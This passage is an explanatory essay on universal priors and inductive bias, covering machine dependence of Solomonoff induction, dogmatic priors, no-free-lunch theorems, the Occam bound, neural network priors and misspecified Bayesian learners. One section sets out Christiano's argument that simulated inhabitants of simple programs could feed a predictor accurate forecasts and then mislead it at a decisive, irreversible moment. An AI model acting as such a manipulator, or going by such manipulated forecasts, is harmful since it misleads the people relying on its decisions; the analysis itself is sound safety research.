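The reason is a symmetry between machines. Suppose a reversible rule relabels outputs, for example by swapping the string "0" with a particular record of a million coin tosses. For any machine U, let U* be the machine that runs every program as U does and then relabels the output. If an interpreter makes U behave as V, the same interpreter makes U* behave as V*. The walk therefore moves from U* to V* exactly as often as from U to V.

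Every universal machine can simulate every other, so the walk can have at most one stationary distribution, and that distribution must give U and its relabelled copy U* the same probability. There are infinitely many relabelling rules, so U has infinitely many copies, all with the same probability. That probability can't be positive, because the total would then be infinite. Since this holds for every machine, all the probabilities would have to be zero, but they must add up to 1. The walk therefore has no stationary distribution.

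The swapping rule also shows why comparing how the two machines imitate each other can't identify the contrived one. U has a short program for "0" and almost certainly needs about a million bits for the record, and for U* these lengths are reversed. Swapping twice restores the original outputs, so each machine needs exactly the same interpreter to imitate the other.

Müller took this as a sign that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would fail too. He did find stationary distributions for some restricted classes of machines, but using one requires choosing a class.

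### Short interpreters in both directions

Leike and Hutter discuss a more modest test. We fix a reference machine U and accept another machine U′ only if each can run the other's programs with a short interpreter. The test is meant to stop anyone from giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. They give upper limits on the interpreter sizes for their own bad machines:

| Machine U′ | Extra bits to run U on U′ | Extra bits to run U′ on U |
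|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | m | A description of U and m, plus a constant |
| Dogmatic prior for a policy π and threshold ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | A description of U, π and ε, plus a constant |

The test can exclude an indifference prior for a long lifetime, but a dogmatic prior for a simple policy is harder to exclude because both interpreters can be short.

To reject the earlier dogmatic machine with the 7-bit interpreter, we would have to set the limit at 6 bits or less. If the same limit applies in both directions, at most 64 machines can pass, because each interpreter of 6 bits or less takes up at least 1/64 of the probability available to U's programs. The test would then accept little more than the reference machine and a few machines close to it.

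Even limiting the interpreter to one bit wouldn't protect an agent from a bad prior. A machine with a one-bit interpreter for U can give half of its weight to the ordinary mixture ξ and half to the environment that punishes disobedience. Any departure from the chosen policy is then worth at most 0.5, so the agent will follow a chosen policy worth 0.51 even if another policy is worth 1 under ξ. The test does work for predictors, since a predictor with the same prior would lose at most one bit.

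The test also depends on the choice of reference machine. If we used the dogmatic machine as the reference, the ordinary machine would pass just as easily, and so would the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter recognise that the test only moves the choice of machine from U′ to U.

### Averaging over all machines

We might try to avoid the choice by giving every machine some weight. Young studied this idea in August 2026 under the name Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction. It uses a "hyperprior" H, which is a prior over machines:

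P_H(x) = Σ H(U) P_U(x).

P_U is Solomonoff's coin-toss prior for machine U. Young proved that these averages form exactly the same class as the ordinary universal priors.

One half of the proof shows that an average of universal mixtures is also a universal mixture. The average gives each hypothesis the mean of its weights. If a hypothesis has weight 1/8 under one machine and 1/1024 under another, and the two machines count equally, its new weight is about 0.063. Averaging cannot turn a positive weight into zero, so the result is still a universal mixture.

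Conversely, every universal mixture is such an average under some hyperprior. To obtain a particular mixture, we put nearly all of the hyperprior's weight on a version of it that is slightly adjusted to cancel out what the other machines contribute. This works for dogmatic mixtures too, so averaging over machines excludes none of the bad priors. Young acknowledges that his method depends on the choice of hyperprior, as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine.

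The hyperprior does allow learning from a dataset of separate sequences. Updating on a sequence multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine assigned to the sequence. If the machine that generated the data has a hyperprior weight of 2^(−1000), the total excess log loss stays below 1000 bits. After 10,000 sequences, the average excess is therefore below 0.1 bits per sequence. Young also shows that the updated hyperprior is equivalent to a single universal machine, so learning from a dataset amounts to replacing the original machine with a better one.

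A predictor can sensibly use data to choose the machine. This doesn't help an agent that follows a dogmatic prior, because nothing it observes while doing so can favour the ordinary mixture over the dogmatic one.

### Agreeing on one machine

In September 2026, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland suggested in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that people agree on a machine instead of searching for a definition. Everyone would adopt the same minimal universal machine U and state their background knowledge separately, in a string q that programs can read. The paper compares U to a computer's command line and q to a snapshot of its disks and the World Wide Web. Someone who prefers a different machine can put its interpreter in q, where a short program can access it.

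Their prior M^q is the coin-toss prior for U when every program can consult q. They compare M^q with any rival predictor that has code p, on any data x, and prove that

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant.

L is total log loss, and I(p : x | q) is the number of bits M^q would save on x if it were also given p. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. A longer code doesn't help by itself, because even an endless supply of random bits would typically save M^q nothing.

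A predictor with next year's sporting results written into its code would have such an advantage, but nobody can write one today. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the expected amount of this kind of information in a program's output is at most the program's length plus a constant, even if the program uses random bits. A short program therefore can't be expected to produce much of it either.

The choice of machine still matters. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for a finite q, the combination of U and q is another universal machine, and M^q is its ordinary Solomonoff prior. The constant in the bound also depends on U. They propose choosing a U that keeps such constants small and is easily accessible from physics, which is again a preference for natural machines. Their approach does make background knowledge explicit, so people can inspect it and argue about it.

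Putting past data in q has a different effect from learning from them in sequence. After a universal predictor has predicted a long run of zeros, the probability it gives to a 1 coming next approaches zero as the run grows. If the run is instead put in q and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive number however long the run is. This is because hypotheses are then judged only on the new data, so the run does not count against those that start with a 1.

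The guarantee covers only log loss, under which a predictor can hedge by giving both symbols some probability. Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails if the predictor has to name one bit. On a sequence built by Putnam's method, M^q would be wrong every time, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. An agent has to choose one action at every step, so the agreement gives it no comparable protection.

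### When the predictor is only approximate

For a predictor that computes its mixture exactly, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the bound. A predictor that has learned from examples only approximates the mixture, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that the choice of machine can then matter far more. The paper considers a predictor trained on sequences drawn from the mixture of one universal machine. On such sequences, the predictor's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits.

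They then test the predictor on environments drawn from the prior of a second machine. Suppose that no environment's complexity differs by more than c bits between the two machines. The predictor's average total squared error exceeds that of the second machine's own mixture by at most

(ln 2)(√(2c) + √(4^c η))²,

which is of order c + 4^c η. The factor 4^c comes from comparing weights. A difference of c bits in complexity changes a weight of 2^(−K) by a factor of up to 2^c, and rescaling each prior so that its weights add up to 1 can contribute another factor of 2^c.

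With c = 10, the bound grows quickly with the approximation error:

| Approximation error η, in bits | Bound on the average excess error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 |
| 0.000001 | 20.9 |
| 0.001 | 941 |

The factor 4^c multiplies only η, so the penalty for an exact predictor still grows in proportion to c. But if c is 100, then 4^c is about 10^60, and no realistic amount of training would make η small enough to offset it.

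A predictor can have a very low training loss and still do badly on sequences that are improbable under its training mixture. Suppose some opening string has probability 2^(−20) under that mixture. If we replace the predictor's next 1048 forecasts after this string with 50/50 guesses, its expected log loss in training rises by at most 0.001 bits. In a deterministic environment that always begins with this string, the same guesses add 524 to the total squared error. Li and Teng prove that for single environments this kind of damage can be as large as their upper bound allows, up to a constant factor. They don't prove the same for the 4^c bound, so changing the machine may do less damage on average than that bound allows.

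Their results also suggest that if we can't decide between two machines, we can draw half of the training sequences from each one's mixture. Neither machine's prior then gives any environment more than twice the weight it had in training. With η = 0.001, now measured against the combined mixture, the bound for either machine is only 0.76, however different the machines are. Although averaging over machines excludes no priors in Young's setting, here it protects against the machines we include, but not against others.

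### Does simplicity do the work?

People who look for a natural machine assume that a universal prior is good because it favours simple hypotheses, so they need to know what "simple" means. Sterkenburg doubts this assumption. The known reason why Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern is dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis have a positive weight. It isn't clear to him what Occam's razor adds to this explanation.

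He supports the point with a theorem about the coin tosses in Solomonoff's construction. A biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as a fair one when we let the machine vary, and so does any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. It is natural to say that the prior favours simplicity when the coin is fair, because shorter programs are then always more probable. But if the coin produces a 1 four times in five, the five-bit program 11111 has probability 0.33, while the two-bit program 00 has probability 0.04. The link with program length therefore depends on how we choose to describe the prior.

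Dominance doesn't even require a universal machine. Young describes a machine that always starts by printing a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so it can't imitate a machine that never prints anything. The probabilities it gives to nonempty sequences still dominate those of every hypothesis in the class.

A defender of simplicity can reply that dominance guarantees only that the number of errors is finite, and the weights determine how large that number may be. With weights of 2^(−K), the limit is low for every hypothesis with a short description. The weights also can't favour complexity without restriction. If a program can approximate a prior's weights from below, there is a constant C such that no hypothesis has a weight above C × 2^(−K). But C can be enormous, so such a prior can still reverse the simplicity ordering of any finite number of hypotheses.

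This reply needs a reason to care about hypotheses with short descriptions, since any prior gives low limits to the hypotheses it favours. Ebtekar and colleagues offer one that doesn't assume the world is simple. They argue that short programs are the methods we could have used instead. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with web access can retrieve it with a short command, so a predictor that uses *Hamlet* is accessible to that person. A prior that favours programs that are short given what we already have ensures that no accessible predictor does much better.

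This is the best available case for simplicity, and it is compatible with Sterkenburg's argument. Dominance explains why the errors eventually stop, and accessibility explains why we should want the limit on them to be low for some rivals but not mind if it is high for others. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their predictor may do badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would have done substantially better.

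### Agents inside simple programs

All of these proposals aim for a natural machine. In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a perfectly natural machine's prior could be open to manipulation.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple physical laws. A universal prior gives these programs substantial weight, because it ignores how long a program takes to run.
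2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and eventually gains control of much of its surroundings.
3. Such a program makes predictions if we add a rule that reads a stream of bits from some place in the simulated universe. The inhabitants can work out which places a simple rule would read and write whatever they like there.
4. The inhabitants may also realise that reasoners elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. To influence one of them, they write a stream that matches the reasoner's data so far and then departs from the truth at a moment that suits their aims.

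These programs matter only if their weight is not much smaller than that of the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and which of its countless places the data come from, such as one particular camera. Christiano argues that the inhabitants don't need to be told the location, because they can concentrate on data streams that influence important decisions, and there may be far fewer of those.

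Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true hypothesis takes 300 bits for the physical laws and 200 for the camera's location, or 500 in total. A simulated universe also takes 300 bits, and the rule for reading from it takes 50. If the inhabitants divide their efforts equally among 2^100 possible streams, the manipulated forecasts for any one stream effectively take another 100 bits, or 450 in total, so they start with 2^50 times the weight of the true hypothesis. If the inhabitants have to cover 2^200 streams instead, the total rises to 550 bits, and the true hypothesis outweighs the manipulated forecasts by the same factor. The argument depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows.

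The usual defence is that a universal predictor's total error is bounded. In the first version of the example, the true hypothesis has about 2^(−50) of the weight as long as the manipulated streams match the data. If the truth is deterministic, the halving argument shows that the manipulation can cause at most about 50 errors. If all the manipulated streams depart from the truth at the same step, the first error rules them all out.

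This defence is correct, but it limits only the number of errors, not their timing. Like the switching rules in the earlier example, the manipulated streams lose no weight as long as they are accurate. The inhabitants can wait for years and then mislead the reasoner about the decision that matters most to them. Fifty errors in a trillion forecasts hardly affect the average, but a single one could lead to an irreversible decision.

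The defence fails altogether if the reasoner is an agent and the false forecast concerns an action that it then avoids. A manipulated stream might predict that pressing a certain button will lead to disaster. The agent doesn't press it, so the forecast is never tested and the stream keeps its weight. The agent would then behave much as if it had a dogmatic prior, even though no designer gave it one.

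No physical reasoner can use an exact universal prior, which weakens the argument. The inhabitants could influence only an approximation, and only if the approximation included their program. A limit on computing time would exclude programs that simulate a universe for billions of years. It could also exclude the true hypothesis, if the only short description of our data is a program that simulates our own universe for just as long.

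## How priors work in supervised learning

In supervised learning, the learner gets a batch of separate examples, each pairing an input with its correct label, such as an email labeled "spam" or "not spam". The usual theory assumes that the examples come independently from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner. Predictors and agents, by contrast, learn from one long sequence in which each observation may depend on everything before it. The supervised learner uses its examples to produce a classifier, a rule that gives every possible input a label. The classifier's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution.

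Many rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree about other inputs, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. Researchers call this basis the learner's inductive bias. In a Bayesian learner, it is the prior. In other learners, it may lie in the set of rules they consider or in a neural network's architecture, and it may never have been written down. A learner with a bad inductive bias usually needs more examples.

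### What the examples leave open

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to tell tasty bowls of oatmeal from bad ones by three yes-or-no features: temperature, colour and smell. There are 8 kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them. After the person has tasted six kinds, four ways of labelling the other two remain. Any prediction for those two is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. The average error over the four cases is 1/2, the same as for guessing.

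Ebtekar and colleagues give a larger example with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Suppose we see that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with this, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, but the remainder of x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) after division by 19 fits the three examples equally well and differs from x at all 16 other inputs.

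In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into the "no-free-lunch" theorems. If we average uniformly over all the ways the world might label inputs, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set. By Wolpert's argument, cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on examples held back from training, is no better justified than picking the method that did worst.

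This conclusion depends entirely on averaging uniformly over all functions. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions gives every possible label the same probability at an unseen input, no matter how many examples they have seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. All algorithms therefore do equally well in such a universe.

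Wolpert replied that other averages favour one algorithm as often as another, so anyone who prefers an algorithm has to justify an average that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this weights all priors equally instead of all functions, which repeats the assumption one level up. They also see no reason to suppose that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution. I think they are right about the burden of proof, but Wolpert's mathematics is still useful. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarises it in a formula where an algorithm's performance depends on how well its preferences among functions match the functions that actually occur.

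A weaker result, which doesn't involve an average, is that for any algorithm that uses only the data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, the learner sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. In some situation its expected error is above 1/4, while another learner makes no errors. Putnam's diagonal sequence gives a similar result for prediction.

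Past experience can't supply the original bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. On three successive days, the creatures face the questions 4, 8 and 11, and any that answer wrongly die. If the first population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen answers a new question correctly on the fourth day, which is no better than before selection. Selection improves answers to new questions only if some functions were more common than others at the start. Likewise, a learner that tries to learn its bias from earlier problems must already have some bias to succeed.

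### What a low prior weight costs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take both data and an input from the user, such as a prior or a set of candidate rules. We can then ask how well an algorithm does relative to the user's input.

The Occam bound answers this question for priors. Let P(h) be the prior weight of rule h, fixed before the learner sees the n examples, and let δ be a small probability that we are willing to accept of the bound failing. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

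true error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2n)).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a single rule h has a training error below its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). If we set t equal to the square root in the bound, this upper limit is δP(h). The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one rule is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for every rule, including the one the learner picks after looking at the data.

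The proof uses P only to divide the risk δ among the rules. P doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, and none of the rules has to be true. With δ = 0.05, the term added to the training error is as follows:

| Prior weight of the rule | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| 2^(−200) | 0.084 | 0.008 |
| 2^(−2000) | 0.264 | 0.026 |
| 2^(−10,000) | 0.589 | 0.059 |

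As in the log-loss bound for predictors, the weight enters only through its logarithm. A rule with weight 2^(−200) needs about 8.4 times as many examples as one with weight 2^(−20) for the same guarantee.

Suppose the learner chooses the rule with the smallest sum of training error and added term. If the best rule has weight 2^(−200), then after 10,000 examples the chosen rule's true error is at most 0.096 higher than the best rule's, with probability at least 90 per cent. After a million examples, the bound is below 0.01. If a rule makes no training errors, we can replace the square root with (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/n. For a weight of 2^(−200) and 10,000 examples, this is 0.014.

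The bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it doesn't guarantee a low training error. Suppose 10,000 different inputs have random labels and the prior treats all 2^10,000 possible labellings equally. Some rule fits every example, but the added term makes the bound on its error 0.589, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that we can apparently prove either that a learner won't overfit or that it won't underfit, but not both. If the set of rules is small, a rule's training error is a good guide to its error on new examples, but the set may contain no good rule. The set of all rules does contain a good one, but the learner can find it only if the prior happens to favour it.

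If all rules in a finite set have the same weight, the bound depends only on their number. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors from a set F. Its expected true error is at most √(ln|F|/(2n)) above that of the best rule in F, whatever distribution the data come from. For a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.026. A learner that picks the rule with the most training errors has an expected true error within the same margin of the worst rule's. These bounds justify preferring the first learner to the second, but they give no reason to choose one set F over another.

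### The prior of a neural network

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this separation of method and bias is harder to make in deep learning. A large neural network can represent an enormous number of functions, including ones that fit random labels, and its designers don't write down a prior over these functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, propose a way to measure a network's prior. They repeatedly set the network's parameters at random, without training it, and record which function it computes. A function's prior probability is the fraction of these trials that produce it.

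They did this for functions that turn 7 bits into one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Each function corresponds to a string of 128 outputs, and the researchers measured the string's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which gives low values to strings with many repeated blocks. Their network had 10 layers of 40 units, and they sampled its parameters 100 million times.

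Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. To test whether this preference matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues needed to change it alone. They used tanh units, for which the preference weakens as the random initial parameters become more spread out, and compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1000 random starting points.

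The network with the stronger preference did much better when the target function was simple. It typically learned functions simpler than the target, whereas the other network typically learned functions that were too complex. The difference in performance shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

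Both networks preferred simple functions. Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of functions, which grows roughly as 2^K with their complexity K. If the prior gives each function a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 together get 2^40 times as much probability as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity levels at a spread of 1 and a strong tilt towards complex functions at a spread of 8.

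A further experiment limited the complexity of the functions the learners could use. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's error grew steadily. The error of the network with spread 1 hardly changed, because its prior made it rarely choose complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

The prior also helps predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks will be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1−ε)^m, and multiplying this by the prior gave a good forecast. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports similar patterns for two standard sets of images. Networks trained on 1000 handwritten digits or 5000 small photographs did worse as the spread of their initial parameters grew. These networks were too large to repeat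 the full calculation, so the evidence that their prior explains the result is less direct.

In the experiments, weakening the preference for simplicity hurt performance on simple targets. Mingard and colleagues couldn't strengthen the preference much, so they didn't test whether its usual strength is best. They also accept that the training method adds preferences of its own, and that recent large models owe much of their success to biases other than simplicity.

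A prior of about 2^(−K) resembles Solomonoff's, and Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the connection, though they say in the earlier version of their paper that it may be superficial. Sterkenburg doubts that the connection helps. The experiments calculate K with one particular compression method, and such a method can miss patterns that a short program would capture. The first million binary digits of π have a short program, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds almost no repetition in them. Any prior also favours the hypotheses that get short codes under some compression method, so resembling one of these methods doesn't make a prior universal.

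*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* extends M's log-loss bound to computable Bayesian models that meet certain technical conditions, but this doesn't resolve Sterkenburg's objection. The bound covers bad models as well as good ones, so it can't explain why a particular network's prior works. Sterkenburg's objection doesn't undermine the experimental findings. He regards them as a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit this bias.

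### When every hypothesis is wrong

The Occam bound holds even if none of the rules is true, but a Bayesian learner doesn't choose its rule by minimising that bound. Peter Grünwald and John Langford's *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007) showed that a Bayesian classifier can stay worse than the best rule in its class however much data it gets, even if that rule has a high prior weight.

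In their construction, each input is an endless list of yes-or-no features, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Hypothesis j is that the label equals feature xⱼ, apart from random mistakes that are equally likely on every input. The learner estimates the rate of these mistakes from the data. Suppose 40 per cent of examples are easy and 60 per cent are hard. On an easy example, every feature equals the label. On a hard one, x₀ equals the label with probability 2/3, and the other features are fair coin tosses. Hypothesis 0 then has a true error of 0.2, and every other hypothesis has a true error of 0.3.

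Suppose the prior gives hypothesis 0 a weight of 1/2 and divides the other half among the remaining hypotheses, with weights that fall only slightly faster than 1/j. After 1000 examples, about 600 of them hard, hypothesis 0 has made about 200 mistakes. With a mistake rate of 0.2, it gives the observed labels a probability of about 2^(−722).

But there are infinitely many coin-toss features, so some match all 600 hard labels by luck. The first such feature typically has a number near 2^600 and a prior weight of about 2^(−620). It keeps nearly all of that weight because it has made no mistakes. Even after allowing for uncertainty about mistake rates, the lucky features outweigh hypothesis 0 by a factor of roughly 2^100.

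On the next hard example, these features are coin tosses again. The learner gets half of the hard examples wrong, so its error is 0.3 when it could have been 0.2. New examples refute some of the lucky features, but others further down the list have matched everything so far. The lead over hypothesis 0 grows by about 0.12 bits per example, so the learner becomes increasingly certain of the wrong answer.

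The model's only error is that, under each hypothesis, mistakes are equally likely on all inputs, whereas the mistakes of x₀ all fall on hard examples. The log-loss bound still holds. The Bayesian mixture mislabels more inputs than hypothesis 0, but its log loss is lower, at about 0.6 bits per example compared with 0.72, because it is confident on easy examples and unsure on hard ones.

With the same prior and data, a learner that minimises the Occam bound avoids the mistake. After 1000 examples and with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.24 for hypothesis 0 and 0.46 for the first lucky feature. The Bayesian learner fails because it lets a 722-bit gain in fit outweigh a 620-bit loss in prior weight, which is sound only if one of its hypotheses is true.

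Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input variables. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), they generated each example by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the inputs were random and the output was a weighted sum of a few of them plus normally distributed noise. On tails, the inputs and output were all 0. The model assumed the same amount of noise in every example, although half of them had none.

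The learner's hypotheses included the best weighted sum, and the data had no outliers. Yet as the data grew, the learner moved its weight to models with more and more irrelevant variables. Extra variables let a model pass closer to the noisy points, so its overall noise level can be lower. The lower noise level makes the points at 0, which every such model fits perfectly, far more probable under the model. Enough data will fix the problem if the number of variables has a fixed limit, as Berk's result on wrong models would suggest, but otherwise the learner can keep adding variables as examples arrive.

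Their remedy is to take the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data and raise it to a power between 0 and 1, so that the data shift the weights more slowly. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by checking how well the resulting weights predict successive examples. With a power of 1/2 in the classification example, hypothesis 0 would outweigh all the other hypotheses together. However, with slower updating, a learner whose model is right needs more data to overcome a bad prior.

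### Inputs that the sample never contains

The fresh examples in the Occam bound come from the same distribution as the training examples. The learner may never have seen most of them, but the training examples are a fair sample of that distribution. The bound gives no guarantee for inputs that the distribution never produces.

Suppose a learner has to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One rule classifies by the background and has a prior weight of 2^(−20). Another classifies by the animal's shape and has a prior weight of 2^(−60). Both rules label every training photograph correctly, so each example multiplies their weights by the same number. The background rule's weight therefore stays 2^40 times larger, however many of these photographs the learner sees. The rules disagree about a photograph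 of a cow on a beach, and the learner will label it a camel only because the prior favors the background rule.

Testing the learner on held-out photographs from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem, since the background rule works on those too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* calls such a rule a shortcut and argues that a preference for simplicity encourages it. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work is probably relying on something superficial. The paper therefore proposes a bias against simple solutions to hard problems. It uses a small network to detect shortcuts, because whatever such a network can learn is likely to be one.

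This doesn't mean simplicity is a bad prior in general. The photographs contain no evidence about cows on sand, so a learner that preferred complicated rules would rely on its prior just as much. A few photographs of cows on beaches would settle the question for either learner.

Rare inputs cause a milder form of the problem. The Occam bound for rules with no training errors allows a rule with a prior weight of 2^(−200) to have a true error rate of up to about 0.00014 after a million examples. All of these errors could fall on one kind of input that makes up 0.014 per cent of the distribution. If that kind later makes up half of the inputs, the rule will be wrong half of the time. The bound limits the overall error rate but not which inputs the errors fall on, much as the bounds for predictors don't limit when errors occur.

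### When predictions decide which labels arrive

In the examples so far, the learner's predictions had no effect on its data. But a bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans sees repayment data only for the people it lends to.

Suppose the bank gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 9 from each default, so lending is profitable if more than 90 per cent of borrowers repay. For one group of applicants, such as new business owners, the bank gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that 85 per cent repay and weight 0.2 to the hypothesis that 95 per cent do. Its forecast is therefore 87 per cent, and it refuses everyone in the group. Because it makes no loans to the group, it gets no labels that could change the forecast. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the bank forgoes an average of 0.5 units per applicant.

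A supervised learner with the same prior would soon recover. If it were trained on the results of 40 loans to randomly chosen members of the group, and 38 borrowers had repaid, its weight on the higher rate would rise from 0.2 to about 0.66. Its forecast repayment rate would then be almost 92 per cent, and it would recommend lending. The bank doesn't recover, even though its prior is only mildly wrong, because it never gets these 40 labels.

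Only underestimates persist, as with the untried arm. If the bank had overestimated how likely the group was to repay, it would have made the loans, seen the defaults, and corrected its forecast.

More loans to other people don't help if the bank's hypotheses treat this group separately. The bank's own checks can also mislead it. If it tests its classifier on past loans, it tests only on people it chose to lend to, and the classifier may do very well on them. The Occam bound fails to cover the refused applicants for the same reason that it fails to cover cows on beaches, but here the bank's own forecasts removed the applicants from the sample.

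The bank can learn about the group by approving a few applicants at random, or by obtaining records from a lender with different rules. Random approvals are a form of exploration. If the true repayment rate is 85 per cent, 40 trial loans lose 20 units on average. Unlike an agent near a trap, the bank can limit this loss in advance by choosing the number and size of the loans. The bank risks no defaults by using another lender's records, but they help only if that lender's borrowers resemble the people the bank refuses.

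The table compares the three settings, with w standing for the prior weight of the true or best hypothesis.

| Setting | What a low prior weight costs | Which data correct it | What may never be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive prediction | At most log₂(1/w) bits of extra log loss over the whole sequence | Every new symbol, whatever the forecast was | Errors about a truth that has no prior weight |
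| Supervised learning | Extra error of order √(ln(1/w)/n) after n examples, if the learner minimises the Occam bound | Labelled examples from the distribution on which the classifier will be used | Labels for kinds of input that the sample leaves out; for a Bayesian learner with a wrong model, also the choice of a worse rule |
| Acting | Possibly a loss at every step, for ever | The results of actions that the agent takes | Too low an estimate of actions that it avoids |
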